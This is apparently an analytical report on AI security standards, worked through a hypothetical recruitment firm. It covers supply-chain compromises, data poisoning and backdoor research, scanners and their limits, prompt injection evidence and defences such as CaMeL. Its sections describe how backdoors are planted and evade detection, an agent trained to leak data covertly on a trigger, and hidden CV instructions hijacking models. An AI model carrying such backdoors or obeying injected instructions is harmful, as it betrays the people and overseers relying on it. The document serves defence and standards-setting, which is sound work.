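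The insurance figures are more interesting because they count events instead of opinions. According to the government, organisations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But nobody assigned the controls at random. A company that seeks certification probably has newer equipment, better backups and a manager who cares about security, so it might have made fewer claims even without the controls.

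A hypothetical example shows how much this selection effect could matter. If 1,000 uncertified firms make 100 claims a year and 1,000 certified firms make eight, the certified firms make 92% fewer claims, but the effect of the controls could still be large or small. If the certified firms would have made 40 claims without the scheme, because they are more careful, the controls prevented 32 of them, or 80%. If they would have made only ten, the controls prevented two, or 20%.

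A 2015 study at Lancaster University avoided this problem by looking at attacks instead of companies. It took 200 known vulnerabilities and assessed whether the five controls would stop an attacker with ready-made tools from exploiting them in small firms' networks. The controls would have at least partly mitigated nearly all of them. This supports the idea that the controls themselves provide much of the protection, although the study assumes that firms apply them properly, which they don't always do.

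The evidence makes a fairly good case for short, prescriptive baselines. A small firm can follow one even if it has nobody who could work out what to do from a framework. Baselines also make it possible to collect evidence, because an insurer can separate customers who hold the certificate from those who do not. That would be hard with a framework as open as NIST's.

The case is weaker for AI-specific threats. Cyber Essentials relies on mature remedies. A patch, for example, removes the flaw it was written for, and an assessor can check whether it is installed. Publishing hashes, limiting queries and restricting access to training data are similar, and a short AI baseline could reasonably start with them. Poisoning and evasion have no equivalent of the 14-day patch. A rule that firms must "clean" their data within 14 days would be precise, but it would not help them identify which examples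 were poisoned.

Cyber Essentials also aims to stop only common, unskilled attacks; determined attackers call for stronger measures. That limit is sensible for ordinary software, because most easy attacks on it have known fixes, but some of the easiest attacks on AI have no reliable fix. A job applicant needs no technical skill to hide an instruction in a CV as white text, so a baseline limited to unskilled attackers would still have to deal with prompt injection.

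EN 304 223 also differs from Cyber Essentials in having 72 provisions instead of five controls, and far fewer fixed limits. If ETSI's assessment method turns the "shall" provisions into pass-or-fail tests, insurers could eventually compare insurance claims from companies that pass and companies that don't. They would need to correct for selection, perhaps by studying suppliers whose customers forced them to comply.

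## A product built from third-party models, datasets and services

Few companies build an AI product entirely by themselves, so a product's security depends on suppliers that a standard may not cover. The recruitment firm's next product is typical. The firm downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a public dataset of CVs so that it can score applicants. Its programmers write the service with open-source libraries. To draft letters to applicants, the service sends requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on another company's computers.

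| Part | What can go wrong | What the firm can check | What only the supplier can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | The file runs malicious code when opened, or the weights contain a backdoor | The file's format and hash, and the model's behaviour in tests | What went into the training, and who could change it |
| Public dataset | Someone has planted examples in it | Its stated origin, its labels and a sample of its contents | How the publisher collected and filtered it |
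| Open-source library | An attacker publishes a malicious version | The version, the signature and any known flaws | Whether its passwords and release system are secure |
| Hosted model | It has a backdoor, changes without notice or leaks applicants' data | Its answers | The weights, the training data and which version is running |

The last column is optimistic about suppliers. A publisher who gathered CVs from the web may have no idea who wrote them.

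### The downloaded model

A malicious model file can compromise the computer that opens it. Many developers save models in pickle, a file format from the Python programming language that stores a model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it. Opening the file carries out those instructions, so an attacker who hides a program among them can steal the firm's passwords before anyone uses the model. Investigators have found numerous malicious repositories of this kind on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), and the site's scanner can miss some because its lists of permitted and forbidden instructions are incomplete.

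The best remedy is a format that cannot hold executable code, such as safetensors, which stores only the model's weights and a short description of their layout. If the firm accepts only this format, it prevents this attack instead of trying to detect it, and an assessor can confirm the rule by looking at the files.

The rule has gaps, though. Some repositories include a separate script for running the model, and that script can be malicious whatever the format of the weights. Some useful models also exist only as pickle files. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a more secure way to load them. Or the firm could convert the file once, on an isolated computer with no stored passwords and no internet connection, and use only the converted copy.

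None of this protects against a backdoor in the model's weights. Such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so a safetensors file can hold a backdoored model as easily as a sound one.

### The public dataset

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a language model's training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities conducted the study jointly.

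They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

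The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four sizes of model. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is close to random. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents.

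The recruitment firm is fine-tuning a model, not training one from scratch, so the researchers' fine-tuning experiments are also relevant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo on data containing a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The firm therefore can't rely on adding more clean CVs to dilute the poisoned ones.

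The study's limits mean that a standard could not adopt its figure of 250 poisoned documents as a safety threshold. Leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the number of documents needed may not stay constant at that size. The researchers chose gibberish, a crude behaviour, because they could measure it during training. A backdoor that subtly raises certain applicants' scores might need more examples or fewer. The researchers also assumed the attacker could already alter the training data, so the poisoned documents never had to get past a filter. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data.

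Checking the dataset by hand would be of limited help to the firm. If 250 of its 200,000 CVs are poisoned and a member of staff reads a random 500, the chance that the sample includes any poisoned CVs is slightly less than even. The reader would then have to recognise one, which is hard if the CV looks normal and has a correct label. Recording the dataset's hash lets the firm confirm later that nobody has changed its copy, but it can't reveal poison that was already there when the hash was recorded.

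### The open-source libraries

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs call more than 100 language models in the same way, so the recruitment firm might well use it to reach the hosted model. On 21 October 2026 the company behind LiteLLM published a malicious version, 1.107.0, without knowing it. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

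1. On 27 May, staff accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. They noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key.
2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a credential there that gave control of all the company's code repositories.
3. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, then started and approved the release with other stolen credentials.

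Approval normally required an account locked to a physical device in the company's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes faster. Wang points out that the attacker had enough access to remove the rule anyway.

The malicious version stole passwords and access keys. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that it ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program in use had nothing to do with LiteLLM. It stayed on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where programmers download Python libraries, for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this is not a count of victims, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote. But the attacker was trying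 stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

A firm whose servers automatically installed the newest version that morning would have had to replace every password those servers could reach. Pinning its libraries, which means fixing the exact version of each, would have kept the firm safe.

Pinning had already protected some users in March, when attackers put two other malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran the official packaged version were not affected because it pinned its libraries. The company believed the attack came through Trivy, a tool it used to scan its own software for security flaws.

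A supplier questionnaire that would satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have been little use before the October attack. After March, LiteLLM hired outside auditors, fixed the flaws that they and others reported, and started paying researchers who found more. The company could truthfully have answered yes to every question about audits while the key it had exposed in May still worked.

Using a hosted model can add a library too, because suppliers often provide one for calling their service. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the library for Mistral, a French AI company, along with more than 170 other packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the attack, it didn't affect LiteLLM's users because LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral directly instead of using the library. The recruitment firm could likewise reduce its risk by using fewer libraries.

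### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a supplier computes the file's hash and processes the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file is unaltered and that the holder of the private key signed it. A valid signature does not show that the file was safe when the supplier signed it.

In the October attack, for example, LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, according to the company. A customer who verified the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from LiteLLM, and then installed it.

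A signature on the downloaded model lets the firm reject a file that an attacker has swapped on the public site. It doesn't help if the training data contained poisoned examples or the developer planted the backdoor. The firm also has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor with a similar name can sign a tampered copy with their own key.

In November LiteLLM moved to "keyless" signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the release process instead of a stored private key. Attackers can no longer steal a long-lived signing key, but the change would probably not have stopped the October attacker, who controlled the release process.

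A provenance record, which lists the source code and process used to produce a file, might have helped more. Ideally, the release system creates and signs this record automatically. In October the release system took its code from an unfamiliar repository. If a record had listed that repository, and customers' software had compared it with the usual one, their computers could have rejected the update. A model's record could list the training datasets and their hashes. The recruitment firm could then see which data the developer used, but not whether the data were clean.

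| Measure | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safer file format | Loading the weights runs no hidden program | Backdoors in the weights, separate scripts |
| Malware scan | The file contains nothing that the scanner recognises | Attacks the scanner doesn't recognise |
| Signature | The file is unaltered, and who signed it | Whether it was safe when signed |
| Provenance record | Which inputs and process the signer recorded | Whether the record is true and the inputs were clean |
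| AI bill of materials | Which parts its author listed | Missing parts, and whether any part is harmful |
| Backdoor scan | The scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect | Other kinds |

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system, with their origins. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were originally designed for ordinary software and now have fields for models and datasets. Neither format determines how much a supplier has to disclose.

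In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for these lists, in seven groups that include models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties. The recruitment firm's list would give the scoring model's name, version, producer and hash, and the model from which the firm made it (its lineage). It would also describe how data flows to outside services such as the hosted model. Whoever compiles the list should sign it, even if they did not produce the parts.

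These details are most useful after something goes wrong. On 21 October, a firm with an up-to-date list could have searched it for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and known within minutes which products to take offline. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, the lineage entries would show which products other companies had built on it.

The elements are voluntary, and the G7 group accepts "unknown" where a producer gives no version. An "unknown" is better than a guess, and a customer can count the unknowns, but a supplier can produce a list that looks complete but reveals little. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reported that the group also calls a list "not sufficient" by itself and says users should connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

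Those tools depend on published information about flaws, which may now come later. LiteLLM has begun to release fixes for its most severe flaws privately before making them public, because AI agents can turn a public fix into an attack before users have upgraded. The reasoning is sound, but a firm outside the private programme could have a perfect list of its components and still not learn of a flaw until the public release.

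Broader guidance followed in July, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from more than a dozen other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces American guidance from 2021. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), the new guidance covers all software, including AI software and software that customers use over the internet, and organisations that buy software should request SBOMs as well as produce them. However, asking for an SBOM does not entitle a buyer to one, and a small recruitment firm may get no reply.

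### Looking for a backdoor

Signatures and lists cannot show whether the weights are sound, so the firm has to examine the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026), the scanner looks for poisoned training examples that the model has memorised and leaks, and for anomalies in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs the words in its input. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

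The results are good for such a young field. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On the harder task of finding backdoors that made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

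Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters because the method cannot repair a model, so a flagged model is usually discarded.

A clean scan is still useful. If one model in 1,000 on a public site had a backdoor of the kind the scanner was tested on, and the scanner caught 88% of them, a clean result would lower the chance of such a backdoor to about one in 8,000. But an attacker who knows about the scanner can use a different kind. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger. It was also tested only on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the firm may want a larger one.

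Other methods produce different evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that finds phrases resembling the trigger without setting off the backdoor. When the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first. This would give an investigator a lead, but not proof. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in the model's weights.

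Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, the probes had an AUROC above 99%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. The probes work while the model is in use, so the recruitment firm could withhold a suspicious score before an employer saw it. It is unknown whether the probes would do as well on a backdoor that a real attacker had designed to avoid them.

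The firm cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* draws this conclusion about ordinary safety training, although a specialised form of training did improve removal in the models tested. Fine-tuning can also add a backdoor if the public dataset contains one, so the firm should scan the model before and after fine-tuning.

Monitoring a model's actions may work better than reading its answers. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an open-weight agent to send data to an outsider when a trigger was present, while its visible answers stayed the same, so a user reading them would notice nothing. The paper's defence checks the agent's actions as it runs and needs neither the weights nor the training data. Such defences vary in quality, and the paper cites an attack on agents that existing products of this type failed to stop. The recruitment firm can more easily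 give its model no way to send data, because a model that only scores CVs doesn't need one.

#### Backdoors that nobody can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by querying it, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with access to all the weights.

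Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove an even stronger result for a large class of networks. Honest training and backdoored training each produce a range of possible models, with some probability for each. The two sets of probabilities differ by a small amount δ, called the total variation distance. If an inspector receives a model that is equally likely to come from either process, then for any test:

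probability of a correct verdict ≤ 1/2 + δ/2

With δ = 0.01, the inspector is right at most 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and more computing power does not help. Whoever holds the secret can find very different inputs that give unusually similar outputs. For example, in a network that scores job applicants, a very weak application might score almost the same as an excellent one.

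Scanning can still be useful despite these proofs. The original white-box proof covers only networks with a single layer and random weights, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), and a later method that extends to language models relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. Most attackers will probably use simpler methods that a scanner has some chance of catching. But the proofs rule out a general certificate that a model has no backdoor, however good scanners become.

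### The hosted model

The recruitment firm can do much less to check the hosted model that drafts its letters. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, so it cannot run on a model that customers reach only over the internet. Backdoors are also harder to rule out in theory, because black-box undetectable backdoors are possible for any class of model, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, whereas the proofs for white-box undetectable backdoors cover particular classes.

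The firm cannot realistically find the trigger by guessing. A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10²⁰ forms, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

A hosted model can also change without notice. The supplier may replace the weights while keeping the same name and web address, and the firm has no file whose hash it could compare. Test results from March may no longer apply in April. Some suppliers offer dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. These are a better choice, but the firm has to trust the supplier not to change them.

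The firm can at least repeat its own tests. For example, it could save 300 invented applicant profiles and have the model write a letter to each applicant every night. A sudden rise in letters that promise an interview would show that something had changed, but not whether an attack, an update or a new setting caused it. The tests would miss a backdoor unless one of the 300 profiles happened to contain the trigger.

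Contracts could fill part of the gap, but standard terms may give a customer no right to audit the supplier. A government department might negotiate that right, but a small recruitment firm usually has to accept the terms or go elsewhere. Even where the EU's AI Act requires a written agreement, for components of high-risk systems, it does not fix the contents. It would also make little sense for thousands of customers to inspect the same model separately. It would be better for one independent auditor with deep access, of the kind that Brundage and colleagues propose, to report to all of them.

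Hosting has some security advantages. The firm never opens a model file from an unknown source, and the supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Forbidding changes to the model would prevent such fixes, so a standard should instead require suppliers to announce changes, before they take effect if possible.

### Who should bear the duty

If the scoring model turns out to have a backdoor, three parties could be responsible: the developer who trained the original model, the recruitment firm that integrated it, and the employer who deployed the product.

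The argument for making the developer responsible is that it chose the training data and can check them once, whereas 10,000 customers would each have to test the finished model with less information. If only customers are responsible, the developer also has little reason to spend money on filtering.

Open-source developers object that they give their work away. They have no contract with the recruitment firm, don't know it exists and earn nothing from its product. They usually license their software without any warranty. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind PyPI, warned that a draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act could make it financially liable for products containing code it had given away. If volunteers faced such liability, many would stop publishing, and companies would lose components that anyone can inspect. The final law requires manufacturers to check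 the free components they use and places only light duties, without fines, on organisations that support open-source projects.

The objection is convincing when the publisher is a volunteer, but much less so when it is a large company that publishes its weights to win users from a competitor. LiteLLM is somewhere in between, since the company gives away a library but also has enterprise customers, whose private version was not affected in October. A free licence is therefore a poor test of who should be exempt. A better test would be whether the publisher makes money from the component, directly or indirectly, and has staff who could do the work.

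The strongest case is for holding the firm responsible for the finished product. It picked the model, knows that the output will affect people's jobs and charges for the service. If a component's origin is unknown, the firm can choose another component, pay someone to test this one or limit what it can do. However, the firm may do everything possible and still miss a backdoor, so its duty should be to take specified precautions rather than to guarantee the result.

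Employers know the least about the model, but only they see what happens to applicants. They can have someone review a sample of rejections and report strange scores. They should not have to investigate the training data, and the firm should not be able to shift its own duty to them by putting a warning in the manual.

### What a standard could require of suppliers

Several precise requirements are possible with the tools that exist today. The time limits are only suggestions.

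| Requirement | Who must meet it | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sign every release, publish its hash and name the model it derives from | Commercial supplier | The signature, the hash and the entry in the bill of materials |
| Revoke any exposed key within 24 hours | Commercial supplier | The record of exposures and revocations |
| Give 30 days' notice of planned changes to a hosted model, and report a compromise within 72 hours | Hosting company | The contract and past notices |
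| Load only model files that cannot run code, or convert others on an isolated machine | Integrator | The files and the conversion record |
| Pin every library and wait seven days before adopting a new version | Integrator | The list of versions and installation dates |
| Scan open-weight models before and after fine-tuning | Integrator | The scanner's version and its reports |
| Have a named manager accept every "unknown" in the bill of materials | Integrator | The signed list |

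The rule on exposed keys would have applied to LiteLLM in May, five months before the attack. Waiting seven days to install new releases would have protected the recruitment firm from all three of the year's malicious LiteLLM releases, because none stayed on PyPI for more than about two hours.

Waiting also delays security fixes. In one of the UK guide's scenarios, a company patches critical flaws within 48 hours, so the waiting rule would need an exception for urgent fixes. Attackers could exploit the exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. The company could reduce this risk by confirming the fix through a second source, such as a government advisory, before installing it.

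The requirements on suppliers also depend on a right of access. The firm can recompute a hash by itself, but it needs that right to see a hosting company's record of revoked keys. A volunteer who publishes a dataset is unlikely to agree to such access, so the practical choice is to use the data with precautions or not at all.

Other requirements would be unenforceable no matter how well they were drafted. A standard could require that "the model shall contain no backdoors" or that "the training data shall be free of poisoned examples", but neither the firm nor an assessor has a test that could establish either. A customer also cannot verify from outside that a hosted model is the same one it tested last month.

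A dishonest supplier is the hardest case. It could plant a backdoor in a model, sign the file, fill in the bill of materials and answer all the firm's questions. The paperwork would not reveal the backdoor, so if the scanner missed it too, the firm's remaining protection would be the limits it had placed on what the model could access and do.

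## Prompt injection and the limits of what a standard can require

Limiting what a model can access and do is also the main protection against prompt injection, in which input text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI EN 304 223 offer little that is specific to this attack. No known method makes a model immune, so the standards committees cannot reasonably require immunity. But they could require protections in the system around the model, where engineers already know several ways to limit the damage.

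### Why SQL injection had a fix

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection will get a similar fix.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. A standard can require parameterised queries, and an assessor can check the code for them.

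A language model has no such blank. David C's example is the same as the recruitment firm's problem. The firm gives the model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. If the CV contains a hidden instruction, nothing in the model's design marks it as text to read but not obey. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give priority to their own instructions. Both make the attack harder, but the model has only a learned tendency to ignore instructions in the CV, not a fixed rule like the database's.

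David C therefore suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful, and that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to use something else.

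### The evidence on defences

The success of a defence depends heavily on how researchers test it. In a static test, they replay a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker see how the system responds and revise the attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Two of the defences try to make the user's request stand out, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Static attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks did so more than 95% of the time. Human attackers, recruited through an online contest with over 500 participants, also beat both.

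The study doesn't show that every system is defenceless. Some of the 12 defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The researchers also tested each defence by itself. They gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, rather than how much computing power that would take.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports, from a smaller comparison, that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones. On a small open model, the strongest static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across several defences, and the strongest adaptive attacks 41.8%. The true gap may be narrower, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable.

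#### The models of 2026

Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models, which were from the 2025 generation, such as Claude 4.5 and GPT-5. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in the contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

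In July, the security expert Bruce Schneier reported results for newer models on an indirect prompt injection benchmark in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%.

Whether 0.2% is good enough depends on what the model can do. Suppose the recruitment firm receives 50,000 CVs a year and 500 of them contain hidden instructions. At 0.2%, about one succeeds, and at 3.1%, about 15 do. If the model only scores CVs, an employer wastes an hour interviewing the wrong person. If it can also email the whole applicant database to a stranger, one success is a disaster. (Most applicants are probably less skilled than the benchmark's attacks, so these estimates may be too high.)

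*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Google DeepMind, provides the most recent evidence, which is less encouraging. It describes attacks by teams of AI agents on seven models in 100 invented scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model. It resisted attacks in every scenario when weaker Gemini models made up to 150 attempts. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted up to 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and up to 320 attempts in 66%. Three leading open-weight models resisted attacks in only 1% of scenarios.

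Google had switched off the usual outer defences around the Gemini models when these figures were measured. The attackers also got feedback after each attempt, which a job applicant normally doesn't. Their goal was to trigger a random, mostly harmless action, so a model that would have refused a harmful action could still fail. In a separate test, a less capable attacker targeted the oldest of the Gemini models with the outer defences on, and broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

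As of December 2026, the best models stop almost every casual attempt, but a capable and persistent attacker can still get through. Kurakin and colleagues' results also show why a threshold needs to specify the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon would pass or fail a requirement to "resist 95% of prompt injections" depending on who attacked it and how many attempts they had.

Companies don't yet report comparable figures either. VentureBeat found that four leading laboratories had each published something different this spring. Anthropic reported a 31.5% hijack rate for a browser agent before safeguards engaged, and the other three gave no equivalent figure. A buyer could easily have concluded that Anthropic had the worst product, when it had made the most thorough disclosure.

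Gray Swan's contest could be the basis for a common test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and names the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's centre CAISI among the partners. But a standard citing it would have to specify the round, because developers can train their models on attacks from earlier rounds.

### NIST's mathematical proof

In June, NIST announced a proof that it says shows no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof is by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, who also led the agency's catalogue of attacks, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May.

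Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner has a policy, Π, that forbids certain prompts. A checker, C, examines a statement T together with a proposed proof p:

C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p is a valid proof of it

The main theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement T for which C(T, p) never equals 1, whatever the proof. The argument adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

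1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt.
2. Pick a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
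3. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
4. This program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever n is, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits.
5. If the program ever output an x, a program shorter than n bits would have produced x, so T would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements. The program therefore never outputs anything, which means that the checker never accepts a proof of T for any x.

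A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This doesn't follow from the steps above, because the statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or forbidden. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the digit 7. There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and for some of them no checker can prove how long a program must be to output that prompt. Yet a simple filter that looks for the digit 7 will catch every forbidden prompt.

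Real policies are much harder to enforce than a ban on a digit because they depend on meaning. Vassilev's informal arguments address this difficulty and are more persuasive than the theorem. Language is ambiguous, so an attacker can disguise a request in countless ways. There are also far too many possible prompts to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of a million tokens allow about 10 to the power of 5,000,000 prompts of the maximum length alone.

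The proof also has limits that would matter to a standards committee. As Vassilev points out, it doesn't show how common successful attacks are or how to find one. It mainly concerns users who try to get forbidden information out of a model, not outsiders who plant instructions in a document. It also gives no reason to think that an attacker can make a model use a tool it doesn't have.

No academic rebuttal seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest to a published objection is a reader's comment on Schneier's July post, where Schneier called preventing prompt injection "impossible in the general case". The reader replied that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different type of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The first point also applies to Vassilev's paper. The second is speculation, but David C's argument is also about current models,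 so a future design could overturn it.

NIST's practical advice is sound, even though the theorem supports it less than the agency suggests. Since nobody can show that a model is secure against all prompts, Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly look for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against those attacks, and that operators plan to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than it is worth. The results of Kurakin and colleagues support the advice more directly, since Gemini 4 Argon became less secure when its attackers improved, even though the model had not changed.

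### Limits outside the model

The strongest requirements don't depend on the model detecting an attack. Suppose the recruitment firm builds an assistant that reads applicants' emails, books interviews and forwards CVs to employers. An applicant's email could contain hidden instructions to forward everyone's CVs to an outside address.

For such cases, David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion on social media. An applicant is not allowed to read other people's CVs, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads an applicant's email. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so the assistant cannot exceed it even if a prompt injection in the email succeeds completely.

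The rule is too strict for some useful tasks. An assistant that could never combine an applicant's email with the firm's own records would be unable to book an interview. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, handles this by separating the planning from the reading. The paper on it, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), was one of the first major publications on this approach, according to David C. Suppose a recruiter tells the assistant to send the CV in Ana's latest email to the hiring manager:

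1. One model sees only the recruiter's request and writes a short program: find the email, pick out the CV, look up the manager's address in the company directory, send the CV.
2. A second model reads Ana's email and picks out the CV. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a policy, such as "send CVs only to addresses from the company directory".

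Hidden instructions in Ana's email never reach the planning model, so they cannot add a step to the program. They may cause the reading model to return the wrong text, but that model can do nothing except return text. If the wrong text were used as the address for the CV, the software would detect that it came from an email and block the message or ask the recruiter.

This security makes the system somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Requests such as "do whatever Ana asks in her email" are especially difficult because the system cannot plan the task before reading the email.

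CaMeL also doesn't protect the firm's original product, CV scoring. If a CV contains a hidden instruction to award full marks, the reading model may return full marks, and the software will pass them on because the plan is to return a score. Limits on actions protect data, money and accounts but don't make a model's judgement trustworthy, so the firm still needs tests and human review for CV scoring.

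Other designs have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a policy, cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack had a success rate of 2.6%, but the paper warns that this was a single weak attack on a weak model. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) claims a proven boundary between levels of authority. No attack in its tests gained the system's authority, but 13% of adaptive attacks still changed what the model wrote, such as by making it produce a haiku.

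#### Human approval

A standard can also require a person to approve consequential steps, such as sending files outside the company or deleting records. This works only if the person can see what they are approving. If the model writes the approval request, an attacker who controls the model can have it describe the theft of 10,000 CVs as a routine backup. Ordinary software should therefore display the recipient, the files and the number of records.

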